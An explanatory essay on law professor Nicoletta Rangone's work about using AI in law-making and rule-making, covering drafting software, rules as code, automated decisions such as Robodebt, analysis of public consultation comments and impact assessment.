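# Nicoletta Rangone on artificial intelligence in law-making and rule-making

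## Rangone's question and the stages of making a rule

Nicoletta Rangone is professor of administrative law at LUMSA University in Rome. She studies how parliaments and public agencies make rules, and since 2022 she has written about using artificial intelligence (AI) to do so. In her main text on the subject, *Artificial intelligence challenging core state functions* (2023), she went through the stages of making a rule, from drafting to later review, and asked what AI could do at each stage, what it could damage and which decisions had to stay with people.

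Her knowledge of rule-making comes partly from practice. According to LUMSA University's *Chair holder* page, she worked at the Italian Competition Authority before entering academia. She has since worked on regulatory reform for the World Bank, several Italian ministries and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its member governments on policy. From 2019 to 2022 she held a Jean Monnet Chair, a teaching post funded by the European Union, in the EU's approach to better regulation.

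In November 2023 the university announced, in *Prof. Nicoletta Rangone, expert for the Italian Impact Assessment Scrutiny Board*, that she had joined NUVIR, a board of five experts with four-year terms. NUVIR checks the quality of the Italian government's impact assessments, in which officials compare the likely effects of the available options before adopting a rule. According to a document of the Italian Senate, the ministry that proposes a rule writes the assessment and sends it to the legal department of the prime minister's office, which relies on NUVIR for help. Rangone argues that AI is unlikely to replace people in impact assessment, work that she has had an official part in judging.

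### From proposal to review

Law-making is the adoption of statutes by parliaments, and rule-making is the adoption of binding regulations by governments and agencies. Agencies now issue large numbers of rules, many of them technical, on matters such as the marketing of medicines, although an older view of the separation of powers left general rules to parliament and individual decisions to the administration. Rangone (2018) pointed out in *Making Law Effective* that the craft of drafting developed around legislation, while regulators are the main users of impact assessments and later reviews.

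Those last two tools and public consultation make up most of what officials call better regulation, the policy of improving rules by gathering evidence and opinions before adoption and checking results afterwards. Rangone teaches that it applies to every stage of the process. Her course, described in *Better regulation advanced* (Rangone, 2021), also draws on behavioural research, since a rule's effect depends on how people respond to it.

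An invented regulation makes the stages easier to follow. A national transport agency wants fewer injuries from rented electric scooters, and its draft has four provisions:

- Rental companies must limit their scooters to 20 kilometres per hour.
- Riders must be at least 16 years old.
- Companies must report every serious accident to the agency within one week.
- Companies with fewer than 50 scooters need not report.

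In her slides for a 2023 talk, *Revolutionary Impact in Life-Cycle of Rules*, Rangone divided the life-cycle of rules into six parts: setting rules, drafting them, writing them as code, assessing their impact, consulting the public, and evaluating them once they are in force. Setting a rule means choosing its content. The agency has to decide whether scooters need regulating, perhaps after reading hospital figures or complaints from pedestrians, and then decide who must follow the rule, what it requires, and what the penalty is. Drafting turns those choices into legal text that fits existing law. For instance, the new text may have to account for an old traffic regulation that classes some scooters as mopeds.

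"Rules as code" is the practice of writing a rule both in ordinary language and in a form a computer can execute. A speed limit or an age limit converts easily, but a term like "serious accident" does not, because somebody has to judge what counts as serious.

The impact assessment would compare the 20-kilometre limit with alternatives such as a limit of 15, a duty to wear helmets, or no new rule. Rangone describes such an assessment as a systematic comparison that covers both intended and unintended effects on the people concerned, regulators, economic sectors and the environment. In the consultation, the agency publishes its plans and invites comments from rental companies, riders, pedestrians and anyone else with a stake. Officials also consult while they assess impacts, so the stages overlap in practice.

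Once the rule is in force, officials apply it to particular cases, which lawyers call adjudication. They decide whether a crash was serious and whether a company that reported it on the eighth day should pay a fine. Rangone discusses adjudication together with rules as code, not as a separate stage, because a program that contains a rule can also apply it. The last stage is ex post evaluation, a review of rules already in force. The Italian Senate describes the Italian version as an assessment, sometimes periodic, of whether a rule has met its aims and what it has cost citizens, businesses and the administration. For the scooter rule, the agency would look at injuries and at whether anyone reads the accident reports.

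The work done at one stage affects later stages. If the agency misreads the comments it receives, it carries the mistake into its impact assessment and then into the rule's text. An agency that writes the rule as code can later test amendments automatically. A study of AI at only one stage will therefore miss some of the benefits and harm that appear at other stages. This is the best reason for Rangone's insistence on looking at the whole life-cycle.

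### What counts as a good rule

Rangone judges AI by its contribution to effectiveness. She considers a rule effective if it reaches its goal with the least burden and without unwanted effects. She took this standard from *Diritto amministrativo effettivo* ("Effective administrative law"), a 2022 book she wrote with the legal scholars Guido Corso and Maria De Benedetto. They described Italian legislation that is vague or opaque, designed without looking at organisational data, and not enforced. In their account, administrative decisions come late and with poor reasons, and sometimes have no result even after a court has ordered the administration to act. They called the lack of effectiveness "the current stumbling stone of administrative law".

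Rangone's term covers what the legal scholar Maria Mousmouti, whom she cites, divides into three: efficacy (the capacity to contribute to the policy's goals), effectiveness (the capacity to bring results) and efficiency (the most benefit for the least cost). In her 2018 article, Rangone had distinguished two sides of effectiveness, compliance with the terms of a rule and behaviour that meets its spirit, and argued that lawyers cannot treat them separately.

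The scooter rule, for example, would fail even if every rental company obeyed the 20-kilometre limit, if most injuries happen when riders hit potholes at 15. Or a limit of 15 might work if riders kept to it, but they find it absurd and learn to disable the device. Rangone wrote that to avoid both outcomes, rules have to be evidence-based, plain, understandable and accepted. From this concern with behaviour, De Benedetto and Rangone (2019) concluded in *La questione amministrativa dell'effettività* that legislators and administrators should draw on psychology and behavioural economics as well as law when making decisions.

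AI affects all four of these qualities. It can find studies and data that the agency's staff would never have reached, suggest clearer wording, and help officials get through thousands of comments that they would otherwise skim. It therefore strengthens the existing tools of better regulation, and Rangone counts it as a new instrument of effective administrative law.

The same software can weaken a rule. If a badly designed program gives less weight to comments with spelling mistakes, the agency loses information about the people who wrote them. Those people may be the ones scooters hit, and they also have less reason to accept the result. Rangone regards trust as an essential element of effective law, so by her standard a faster procedure can produce a less effective rule.

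### The gap she found in 2023

By 2023 researchers had written a good deal about AI in administration and in the courts. Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia used software to forecast burglaries, French officials used it to choose restaurants for health inspections, and courts were trying out case-law search and automatic transcription. Rangone found research on AI in law-making and rule-making scattered across philosophy, parliamentary law, economics, computer science and several other fields, but none that covered the whole life cycle of a rule.

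She added that the scholars concerned "hardly quote each other". On machine-readable rules, for example, specialists in drafting asked how such rules would change the writing of legislation, while specialists in regulation asked what would happen when computers applied them to people. She supports the remark with this example and not with a count of citations, so it is best read as her impression from reading the literature. She found hardly any literature on some other stages, including impact assessment. Others were better covered, and she draws heavily on American work, including Cary Coglianese's 2004 article on electronic rule-making and Catherine Sharkey's 2023 report on the use of algorithms to review old regulations. She found no account that connected the stages.

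A year later, Rangone and Luca Megale, a research fellow in administrative law at LUMSA, still called such studies limited in *AI for regulation and the (EU) regulation of AI* (2024). They gave eight examples, nearly all about parliaments or law-making. The figures they collected suggest that one reason for the imbalance is that there had been less to study. In 2020, one parliament in ten reported using any AI-based tool. By 2023, US federal agencies had more than 700 known AI systems, and researchers had found more than 800 cases in the EU's public sector.

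### Her texts on AI and rules

Rangone's own writing on the subject begins with *A Regulatory Reboot Cannot Neglect Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in December 2022 in The Regulatory Review at the University of Pennsylvania. She addressed it to the OECD, whose *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2021* had discussed using AI to direct inspections to the riskiest businesses and had touched on rules as code, but had not worked out what AI could do for rule-making or what the dangers were. Rangone asked the OECD to work out both and to issue recommendations.

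Rangone turned to the OECD for two reasons. First, European law, both in force and in draft, dealt with automated decisions about individuals and left the status of AI in rule-making unclear. Second, OECD advice had changed national practice before. She credited its guidance on inspections with Italy's successful use of AI to plan them in some regions. She also complained that the public often learned about a government's AI from press releases or lawsuits, and cited the city of Helsinki's public register of its AI applications as a better model.

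The inspections precedent is encouraging but limited, since inspectorates apply rules that others have made. An agency or parliament setting a speed limit makes a political choice that international guidance can inform but not settle. Rangone soon went beyond guidance. In the 2023 article, which she presented at a symposium in Barcelona that September, she called for national legislation on the use of AI in regulation.

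The article also brings in large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise and classify it), which Rangone did not discuss in the essay. They come up in connection with drafting, setting rules and consultation. The essay came out only two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In their 2024 chapter, Rangone and Megale extended the analysis to the EU AI Act and examined whether it covered these uses. Rangone wrote the parts on consultation, impact assessment and the review of existing rules, and Megale wrote those on drafting, rules as code and the Act. In November 2024, Di Porto, Fantozzi and two colleagues, including Rangone, published *Mining EU consultations through AI*, an empirical study that tested whether text-analysis software could improve how the European Commission groups the opinions it receives. In *Risks Without Rights?*, Rangone and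 Megale (2025) sorted the uses of AI into three classes by how close they are to the decision and argued that the Act neglects the uses that matter most.

### Support for people, and the question of legitimacy

The position in all these texts is that AI should support the people who make rules and leave the decisions to them. Rangone singles out two ways AI could overstep this role. It may "surreptitiously dictate the content of rules", or it may in practice restrict the right of affected people to be heard. She argues that either would violate the separation of powers and the rule of law, and so call the rule's legitimacy into question.

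Effectiveness alone could not support this argument. If the transport agency let a program pick the speed limit and read none of the comments, it could still happen to choose a limit that cuts injuries at little cost, and the rule would be good judged by its results. Rangone could answer that people will not trust a rule made this way and will comply less, but that prediction could be wrong, especially if nobody finds out how the rule was made. She has a stronger answer that does not depend on the outcome. Her earlier paper, *Tools for effective law*, describes the quality and effectiveness of rules as aspects of their legitimacy, which leaves room for other aspects, such as who made the decision and whether the people it binds had a chance to object.

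Rangone does not object to every rule that a machine helps to set, so the word "surreptitiously" matters here. She accepts that a law may openly hand a narrow task to an algorithm. The harder case is an official who receives three possible speed limits in ranked order and approves the first. The official formally makes the decision but never learns that the program put a low value on injuries to pedestrians.

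## Drafting rules, writing them as code and letting software set them

Software can help someone write and check the text of a rule, it can apply a finished rule to particular cases, or it can set the content of the rule itself. Rangone wants people to keep making the decisions, which becomes harder as software does more of the rule-maker's work.

### From editing tools to 82 million amendments

Much drafting software contains no AI. SOLON, a system that researchers described in 2000, turned 254 of the Flemish government's drafting guidelines into an algorithm. The European Commission's editor, LEOS, saves drafts in a structured format that other EU institutions can also use, and AT4AM handles amendments in the European Parliament. In Lawmaker, which the UK and Scottish parliaments and governments developed, a user edits a copy of a bill and the program writes the matching amendment. If someone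 changed 20 kilometres per hour to 15 in a copy of the scooter rule, a program like this would write the instruction to replace "20" with "15".

In 2023 Rangone treated these tools as digitalisation and used the term AI only for programs that do more, such as suggesting clearer wording. A year later Rangone and Megale listed AT4AM and Lawmaker among uses of AI. The earlier usage is more helpful because a program that turns an edit into an amendment leaves every choice to the user. Newer functions can influence those choices. Experimental features of LEOS suggest definitions and legal references that suit a bill's subject, and a drafter who accepts a suggested definition may change who has to obey the rule.

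Politicians can also use drafting software to stop a parliament from working. On 23 September 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a senator of the Northern League, filed 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform that would have replaced the Italian Senate with a weaker chamber. According to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015), a program generated the amendments by changing a full stop or a letter in the same sentence. Senate rules required officials to print each amendment on a separate sheet, which would have taken 412 tonnes of paper.

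Rangone, relying on another author, wrongly dates the episode to 2016 and wrongly attributes it to the technology behind large language models. Notarstefano (2016), in *Automated Clustering of Similar Amendments*, traced an opposition senator's amendment software to "article spinning", a trick for filling websites with variations of one text. The user writes a template with alternatives at certain points, and the program prints every combination, which requires no understanding of language. A template with 27 such points and two alternatives at each gives more than 134 million versions.

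The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, refused to accept the mass of amendments. In the official record, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), he put their number at 85 million and said that assessing them all would take about 17 years. The amendments the League had already filed in committee remained, and Blitz Quotidiano counted some 383,500 still to be dealt with. Several senators objected to the precedent. Senator De Petris pointed out that the Senate's rules set no maximum, and that a later president might find a hundred or five hundred amendments too many. Senator Zanda, who supported Grasso, wanted a handwritten signature on every amendment.

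Rangone expected the remedy to come from AI and pointed to a tool the Senate was experimenting with. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) describes this tool, Similis, which groups similar amendments so that senators can vote on them together. Similis reduces each amendment to a list of its words and how often they occur, leaving out common words such as "the". It then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, a number that is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Every pair of amendments in a group must score at least 0.8.

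This method could not have handled Calderoli's 82 million amendments, because it has to compare every pair. A file of 1,247 amendments requires about 777,000 comparisons, and 82 million would require more than three quadrillion. Agnoloni and colleagues designed the method for files of a few thousand, where it can save staff a good deal of sorting, including when an opposition party files many near-copies to cause delay.

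Rangone and Megale warn that such a tool could hide an amendment that resembles others in wording but has a different effect. The tests support this warning. Senate staff sorted two files by hand, and the researchers measured how closely the program's sorting matched theirs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.95 on one file and 0.71 on the other. Many of its mistakes on the second file involved amendments that deleted different numbered items of the same paragraph, because their texts differed by only one digit. When the researchers replaced each reference to a part of the bill with a single code word, the score on that file rose to 0.87.

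That fix would not catch every such mistake. Suppose one amendment to the scooter rule replaces "20 kilometres per hour" with "15 kilometres per hour", and another with "25 kilometres per hour". The first tightens the rule and the second loosens it, yet their similarity is above 0.9. In *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings*, Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues (2024) tried language models that represent the meaning of a text instead of counting its words. Their system scored 0.73 on nearly the same difficult file, slightly better than basic Similis but well below the version with code words. It ignored which article of the bill each amendment concerned. Someone who knows the bill therefore still has to check the groups. The IPU, an association of national parliaments, includes this check in the procedure it describes in *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool*.

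### First drafts by language models

Rangone foresaw that large language models could write a first draft of a law, a citizens' bill, or a text for parliament based on comments from a consultation. By April 2023 the US Congress had 40 ChatGPT licences and was considering using them for tasks that included drafting bills. Rangone and Megale found that one office of the US Department of Education was using AI to suggest first drafts of working papers, which are not binding. They also found that Argentina's Chamber of Deputies was developing a tool to draft legislation.

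In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Megale recounts the case in LUMSA University's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Councillor Ramiro Rosário asked the chatbot for a proposal to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He then put the answer before 35 colleagues without changing it or saying where it came from.

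The case shows that by 2023 a general-purpose chatbot could produce a short ordinance that a council would pass without changes. It is weaker evidence about long or technical laws, and the vote does not prove that the ordinance was good. A person had chosen the ordinance's aim, but the councillors could not ask which details Rosário had wanted and which the chatbot had supplied.

Such details can matter a great deal. Rangone quotes the drafting scholar Wim Voermans, who described drafting as an open process in which the drafter weighs different solutions. The scooter rule exempts companies with fewer than 50 scooters from reporting accidents, but it is unclear whether a company with 60 scooters, 15 of them in the repair shop, has to report. A language model might write "scooters in service" because the phrase sounds natural, and the company would be exempt. An official who reads only for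 style would miss that the program's wording was a policy choice.

Bresciani and Palmirani (2024) are less worried. In *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, they find AI that assists legislators "far less problematic than commonly believed". Parliaments already employ officials who draft and translate for elected members, and consult experts whose reasoning most members cannot check. Bresciani and Palmirani argue that if this is acceptable, similar help from a machine is acceptable in principle. But they ask for safeguards that Rangone's 2023 article hardly discusses: parliamentary control over the systems used, people who can carry on if those systems fail, and fair access for every party. Without fair access, a rich party could gain influence that voters had not given it.

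They acknowledge that their comparison has a limit. Other experts can dispute an expert's opinion in public, but when a program finds a pattern in more data than any person could examine, members of parliament can only accept or reject the result and have little to debate. An ordinary draft is easier to debate because everyone can read it.

### Rules as code

Rangone sees some benefits in writing rules as code even before a computer applies them. The drafter has to remove ambiguities, and a computer can then check the code for contradictions with other rules. She cites Danish government guidance that contrasts "majority of the year", which somebody has to interpret, with "more than 250 calendar days per year", which a computer can check. The example also illustrates her warning that simplifying a rule for a computer can distort it. Somebody who spends 200 days of the year in Denmark is there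 for the majority of the year but would fail the 250-day test.

Governments have mostly coded rules that consist of calculations. New Zealand coded parts of its Immigration Act to work out whether an applicant had spent enough time in the country. A French website built on the OpenFisca platform lets people estimate their social benefits, and the finance ministry of the United Arab Emirates has begun using the same platform to turn laws into algorithms. In these cases, people still write the rule, and the code helps others find out how it applies to them.

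Rangone's example of a rule that suits automatic decisions is the age limit for airline pilots. She quotes part of an EU provision, which bars licence holders who have reached 60 from piloting commercial flights. A computer needs only a date of birth to apply that part. She leaves out that pilots aged 60 to 64 may still fly as members of a multi-pilot crew, and that the bar becomes absolute at 65. A programmer who coded only the part she quotes would ground many pilots whom the law allows to fly.

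A fixed limit also grounds some pilots who are healthy and very experienced. Rangone therefore considers an alternative from the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in which AI estimates the risk each applicant poses. The AI might draw on medical records, data from training flights and social media posts, and it could treat age both as a health risk and as a sign of experience. She thinks this could make flying safer than a single age limit would.

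The gain in precision makes a decision harder to contest. A pilot who loses a licence under the age rule can check the date of birth and the text of the law, but a pilot whose risk score is 0.31, when the limit is 0.30, would have to find out which of several hundred data points raised the score and whether the program weighted them correctly. Rangone counts traceable decisions among the benefits of rules as code, but the decisions of a program that learned its weights from data are not as traceable as those of a coded age limit. Somebody also has to choose the 0.30 limit, which sets how much risk passengers should bear. It therefore belongs in the rule, where people can see and debate it.

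Automatic decisions can go wrong even when the rule looks simple. EU law sets rest periods for lorry drivers, and police use software to read the device that records a driver's hours. Research cited by Rangone found that the software produces many wrong results, mainly because the regulation is unclear, and these errors can lead to instant fines. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because it falsely assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits, and the system would send a debt notice. The scheme led to a class action settlement of more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

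The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automation removes procedural guarantees at two levels. When programmers turn a rule into code, they in effect make rules, and the public has no chance to comment on them. When the program decides a case, the person affected may not get proper notice of what the agency intends to do. Notice can also be confusing. In an Australian tax case that Rangone and Megale cite, a computer-generated letter told a taxpayer that the tax office had waived most of the interest on a debt. The court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had reached one.

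Rangone sets two other views beside Citron's. Coglianese and Lehr held that due process depends on how well a particular system works and whether the agency has validated it properly. Michael Livermore replied to Citron in a 2020 chapter, though Rangone mentions his specific replies without explaining them. He also argued there that coded law would be "more legislative", meaning that the legislature would decide the law's exact shape and leave less to judges and officials.

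Coglianese and Lehr give a good test for the second level. Robodebt would have failed it, because checking the program against a sample of real payslips would have revealed the error. Their test does not help much with the first level, because a program can work perfectly and still contain a definition that nobody outside the agency has seen. Livermore's point helps only if the legislature itself adopts the code. Dual drafting is probably the best answer to Citron's first objection, if the agency publishes the code with the text during the consultation. Rental companies could then object that the program counts a sprained ankle as a "serious accident". Few scooter riders will read code, so the agency would also have to explain such choices in ordinary language.

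Rangone concludes that legislators and agencies should write rules as both text and code only in selected fields. Road traffic law suits the method, while general principles and terms such as "good faith" do not. She also thinks the work is too slow for most legislation and suggests starting with particular areas of regulation. This is sensible, but the lorry drivers' case suggests that choosing a suitable field is not enough. The rules on their rest periods belong to road transport and consist largely of numbers, and the software still made mistakes. The agency should decide for each provision whether to code it, and rewrite any unclear provision first.

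Part of the argument about time is out of date. In 2021 the rules-as-code specialist Jason Morris wrote that there were too few examples to train AI to translate rules into code. Language models now write code routinely, so a first version may take minutes. Lawyers still have to check whether the code matches the law, and people who rely on the code will suffer if it does not.

### Software that sets the rule

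With rules as code, people choose the content and a computer applies it. Rangone also describes laws that leave part of the content to an algorithm. Under a 2015 EU regulation, electricity market operators use algorithms to set prices between utilities and to allocate capacity on the lines that connect market areas. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Italy gave each region or municipality a colour based on regular risk assessments, and the colour determined the restrictions on businesses and residents there.

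Neither example is strong evidence that AI can make rules. In both cases, people had already decided what the calculation was for and what would follow from each result. The electricity algorithm calculates a result using a method that people set. Rangone calls the Italian system AI, but fixed indicators and thresholds could do everything she describes.

Her more important point is that the public could in theory comment on the rule that gave the algorithm its role, but not on each result. Suppose a government consults on a colour system in the spring, and a region turns red in November. A restaurant owner there could have commented on the indicators, but could not have known that the November figures would include old test results. By the time the owner can point out the mistake, the restaurant has closed. Rangone recommends that the first consultation disclose the use of AI, the reasons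 for it and the risks. That would improve comments on the design, but people still could not comment on later results.

Companies that trade electricity influence each price through their bids, though households do not bid. Residents of an Italian region had no comparable say in its colour. A quick way to report wrong data would have helped them more than another consultation on the whole system.

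Bresciani and Palmirani discuss "dynamic rules" of this type, such as a speed limit that changes with the weather. They compare these to ordinary conditional rules, which also depend on changing facts. For instance, a law can tie the maximum legal interest rate to the average rate that banks charge. They see three dangers. If the criteria are vague, parliament has handed over its power. If nobody can verify the analysis, courts cannot review it properly. If the rule changes too often, people cannot know what it requires. A scooter limit that drops to 15 in the rain, with a sign on the handlebar, would avoid all three. A limit that a program sets to "optimise urban mobility" would be too vague, because the agency has not said what counts as better mobility.

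### Whether AI can replace the rule-maker

Rangone holds that algorithms can seldom replace legislators and regulators. Her argument combines a claim about what AI can do with a claim about who should decide, and the claim about capability has held up poorly. She quotes Daniel Lovric, who wrote in a 2022 paper on legislative drafting, two months before ChatGPT came out, that AI could produce a "rough but credible" first draft. He added that such drafts "would likely be very rough and contain fundamental flaws". In 2023 the Porto Alegre council passed a chatbot's text unaltered, and language models have improved greatly since. Rangone and Megale themselves expected in 2024 that AI would get better at drafting.

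She also relies on Coglianese and Lehr, who argued in 2017 that machine-learning algorithms only predict and so cannot explain how a regulation would cause its effects. That fairly described programs that estimate, for example, which restaurants will fail an inspection. But a current language model can set out several ways a speed limit might reduce injuries and suggest how to test them. It may get them wrong, as officials do, but the claim that AI cannot attempt the task is no longer true.

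Coglianese and Lehr gave a second reason, which does not depend on the state of the technology. Writing a rule requires value judgements about whom to regulate, what to require and how severely to punish. If the transport agency gives a program a figure for how many minutes of riders' time are worth one broken wrist, the program can calculate the best speed limit, but setting that figure is a political decision. A program could also propose a figure, perhaps with good arguments, but the people subject to the rule never gave the program authority to choose one.

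Bresciani and Palmirani reach the same conclusion from constitutional law. Most constitutions prevent a parliament from giving away its legislative power, both to protect an open process in which minorities take part and to keep power from concentrating. Letting AI write a whole law would break this principle, however good the law was, and could shift power to the system's developers.

They disagree with Rangone about when AI is only assisting. In their view, it assists as long as the law leaves the decision to people, even if a member of parliament relies on it without question. They see that reliance as a political choice, for which voters can punish the member. Rangone looks at what happens in practice and objects when AI dictates a rule "surreptitiously". The Porto Alegre ordinance was acceptable by their test, because the councillors voted and were free to reject it, but at least suspect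 by Rangone's.

I think Rangone is right in this disagreement, because voters cannot punish a reliance on AI that they do not know about. Her concern becomes more pressing as drafts improve, because an official has to go through a rough draft line by line and make decisions along the way, but can send a polished one straight to a vote.

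## Consulting the public, assessing impacts and reviewing existing rules

In her 2023 article, Rangone found that online public consultations had only partly brought the lower costs and wider participation that many people expected when governments introduced them some twenty years earlier. Well-organised firms took part more, but citizens and very small companies did not, and some consultations drew more comments than officials could read. In 2014, Italy's education ministry received 270,000 comments on a school reform and used language software to process them. A single official reading one comment a minute, eight hours a day, would have needed more than two years.

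### Sorting the comments

Most consultation software removes duplicate comments and groups the rest by topic or tone. The European Commission's system, DORIS+, also picks out key phrases and names. Suppose the transport agency receives 3,000 comments on its scooter rule, and 1,800 of them are copies of a letter from a riders' club. Removing the copies saves days of work, but if the software then reports 1,201 comments, it has counted the club's 1,800 supporters as one. Fabiana Di Porto, who teaches law at the University of Salento, warned of this in *Analyzing Language to Identify Stakeholders* (The Regulatory Review, 2022).

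According to Rangone, the European Commission's guidance and the European Court of Auditors both recommend analysing campaign responses separately. Most American commentators consider mass comments useless or even harmful, though the legal scholar Nina Mendelson argues that they can contain local knowledge as well as opinions. An agency that receives 1,800 near-identical letters about a speed limit does not have to adopt the limit the senders want, because a consultation is not a vote, but it still needs to know how many letters there were. Some senders will also have added details of their own, such as a fall at a particular crossing, and a program that deletes near-copies would delete those details too.

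Informal language causes a similar loss. From a comment like "one of those things nearly took my hip out by the chemist's", the agency can learn that people ride scooters on the pavement there. But a program that sorts by keywords may file the comment under "other", because it does not contain the words "pedestrian", "injury" or even "scooter".

Software can also map the groups with a stake in a rule. Officials usually start from standard categories, such as businesses and citizens. Rangone hopes that AI could identify the affected groups more precisely, so that the agency can hold a meeting for people who are unlikely to submit written comments. Di Porto and her co-authors tried sorting respondents by their use of key terms. One technique, word embedding, represents a word by the words that usually surround it. If small firms write "gatekeeper" near "fees" and large ones write it near "innovation",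 the program will represent the two uses differently. In two EU consultations on online platforms, the method separated individuals and micro organisations, small organisations, and medium to large ones, but it cannot identify people who submitted nothing.

### Similar words and shared opinions

Rangone then worked with Di Porto, Paolo Fantozzi and Maurizio Naldi on misclustering, which means grouping together responses that differ, so that a view looks more or less widely held than it is. Di Porto and colleagues examined 830 responses to the Commission's proposals for the AI Act and for two laws regulating online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

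They compared the wording of the responses using TF-IDF, a measure that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in one text and the fewer other texts contain it. In comments on scooters, "scooter" would get almost no weight, while a rarer word such as "pothole" would get a lot. They compared the meaning of the responses using BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists.

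Small and medium companies had low similarity on all three proposals and by both methods, although the European Commission had put them in one opinion group. The same was true of citizens and consumer associations on the Digital Services Act. The Commission counted 2,863 responses to its consultation on that act, 66% of them from EU citizens (roughly 1,900) and 0.4% from consumer and environmental organisations (about a dozen). A summary that pooled these two groups would mostly describe the citizens' views.

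The result holds for three proposals and two methods, so it is probably not a quirk of one technique. But it concerns language, and people who use similar language can still disagree. For example, the invented comments "The speed limit is sensible and the age limit is absurd" and "The age limit is sensible and the speed limit is absurd" contain exactly the same words, so TF-IDF treats them as identical, although the writers disagree about both limits. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) reports that TF-IDF was a poor indicator of shared opinion on many datasets, as were two methods meant to capture meaning. It proposes comparing how favourable each text is towards each subject it mentions.

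It is just as easy to mistake a difference in wording for a difference of opinion. A medium-sized company's lawyer may send twelve pages on proportionality while the owner of a small one writes "leave us alone", though both want the agency to drop the rule. There is some evidence, however, that opinions do differ with company size. *Computational Analysis of the DSA&DMA*, an earlier study that Di Porto co-wrote, found that medium and big organisations viewed a key term more favourably than small ones did.

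Similarity scores alone cannot support Di Porto and colleagues' conclusion that computational tools reduce misclustering. Testing it would require someone to read a sample of the responses, record what each respondent wanted, and check whether the software's groups or the Commission's matched those positions more closely. The scores do give the Commission a good reason to read responses from small and medium companies separately. They also support the study's call for one consistent method that others can repeat, because the human method it would replace is hardly transparent. In *Input analysis for two public consultations on the EU Clinical Trials Regulation*, Langhof, Lander and Strech (2016) examined consultations from 2009 and 2011 and could not establish how the Commission had processed the input or how far it had used it.

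### Language models as readers and writers

Newer language models have no trouble with the two comments about speed and age. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four such models 1,260 comments on a US rule about the food that shops must stock if they accept food benefits. On 150 comments that people had labelled, the models correctly identified support or opposition about 93 to 96% of the time.

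The models differed much more in the arguments they identified. GPT-5.4 found 237 themes on average and Mistral-Medium 137. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of themes and 0 means no theme in common, two different models scored 0.03 on average, and one model given two versions of the same instructions scored 0.13. Part of the difference is in vocabulary, since "cost" and "expense" count as different themes. Even so, an agency's choice of model determines the list of arguments its officials will see, and a check on support and opposition would not reveal this effect.

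Najera and colleagues also gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up. This hid the deeper disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes three arguments still gets one label. In a smaller test, a person labelled 40 comments, then revised those labels after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often introduced an interpretation not found in any of the models' labels. One person and 40 comments are thin evidence, but the test illustrates how an agency could miss interpretations if nobody reads the original comments.

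Another approach is to make the software's work easy to check. In *Traceable by Design* (2026), Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues built a system to analyse the 4,322 usable responses to the Commission's call for evidence on a planned Digital Fairness Act, which concerns online consumer protection. The system splits long documents into paragraphs, discards those that look like garbled text, and sends the rest to a language model. The model names each topic and must copy out a passage that supports it. An official can click from a topic to the quotation and then to the original paragraph, and can see which paragraphs the model never received.

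The system produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotations, of which 99.1% (all but about 190) matched the source. It also found subjects outside the seven categories that Bertaglia and colleagues had set in advance, including age verification and digital ownership. It first gave these subjects 1,458 labels, many of them near-duplicates, and the researchers merged these into 224 using software and some manual review.

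A genuine quotation proves that somebody wrote those words, but not that the label fits or that the model found everything that mattered. The researchers leave a systematic test of the topics' quality to later work. They report that the filter for garbled text does badly with tables and itemised recommendations, which is where a trade association may put its demands. The system also records topics, not positions, so a count of responses on age verification includes people for it and against it. A large count also doesn't mean that many people thought of the subject independently. *Digital Fairness Act Public Consultation* describes a massive wave of comments from citizens influenced by a campaign by video game players.

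Still, this design addresses Rangone's worry better than a summary does, because an official who doubts a result can look it up. A chatbot makes that harder. *Towards Effective EU E-Participation* (Sprenkamp, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2025) presents AskThePublic, a chatbot that answers questions about comments on the Commission's website. It retrieves a fixed number of comments that most resemble the question, has a language model summarise them, and lists the sources. The 11 people who tried it liked the structured answers and the translations. None had worked on citizen participation before, so the test is about convenience. It cannot show whether a few comments that resemble a question represent the thousands that AskThePublic did not retrieve.

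People can also use language models to write comments. A pedestrian could ask one to turn the remark about the hip into a paragraph on the risk to people with limited mobility, which officials are more likely to take seriously. Rangone welcomes this use. But a rental company could use the same model to produce 5,000 letters, each worded differently, and software that looks for duplicates would find none. Software that groups comments by meaning would catch the letters, but it would also catch comments from real people who happen to agree, and officials could not tell the two apart from the text alone. An agency can partly protect itself by giving more weight to the details a comment reports, such as a place, a date or a repair bill, than to the number of similar comments. Rangone concludes that AI cannot take over the review of comments and does not decisively solve the problem of who takes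 part.

### Assessing impacts before adoption

An impact assessment forms part of the official reasons for a rule, even when the legislator decides against its findings. Other people must therefore be able to follow and repeat it, and for Rangone this means it must identify causes, not only correlations. Suppose a program finds more scooter injuries per ride in cities with a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour than in cities with a limit of 25. If it only extrapolates from that pattern, it will recommend the higher limit. But the cities with the lower limit may have chosen it because their streets were already dangerous.

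In *The way forward for better regulation in the EU*, an analysis for the European Parliament, Sartor (2022) explains that a forecast predicts how things will probably develop, but choosing a policy requires an estimate of the difference each option would make. The transport agency could compare the change in injuries in cities that lowered their limits with the change over the same period in similar cities that did not. Language models can now help with such comparisons, so Rangone's demand for causes is better read as a standard for the assessment than as a limit on AI.

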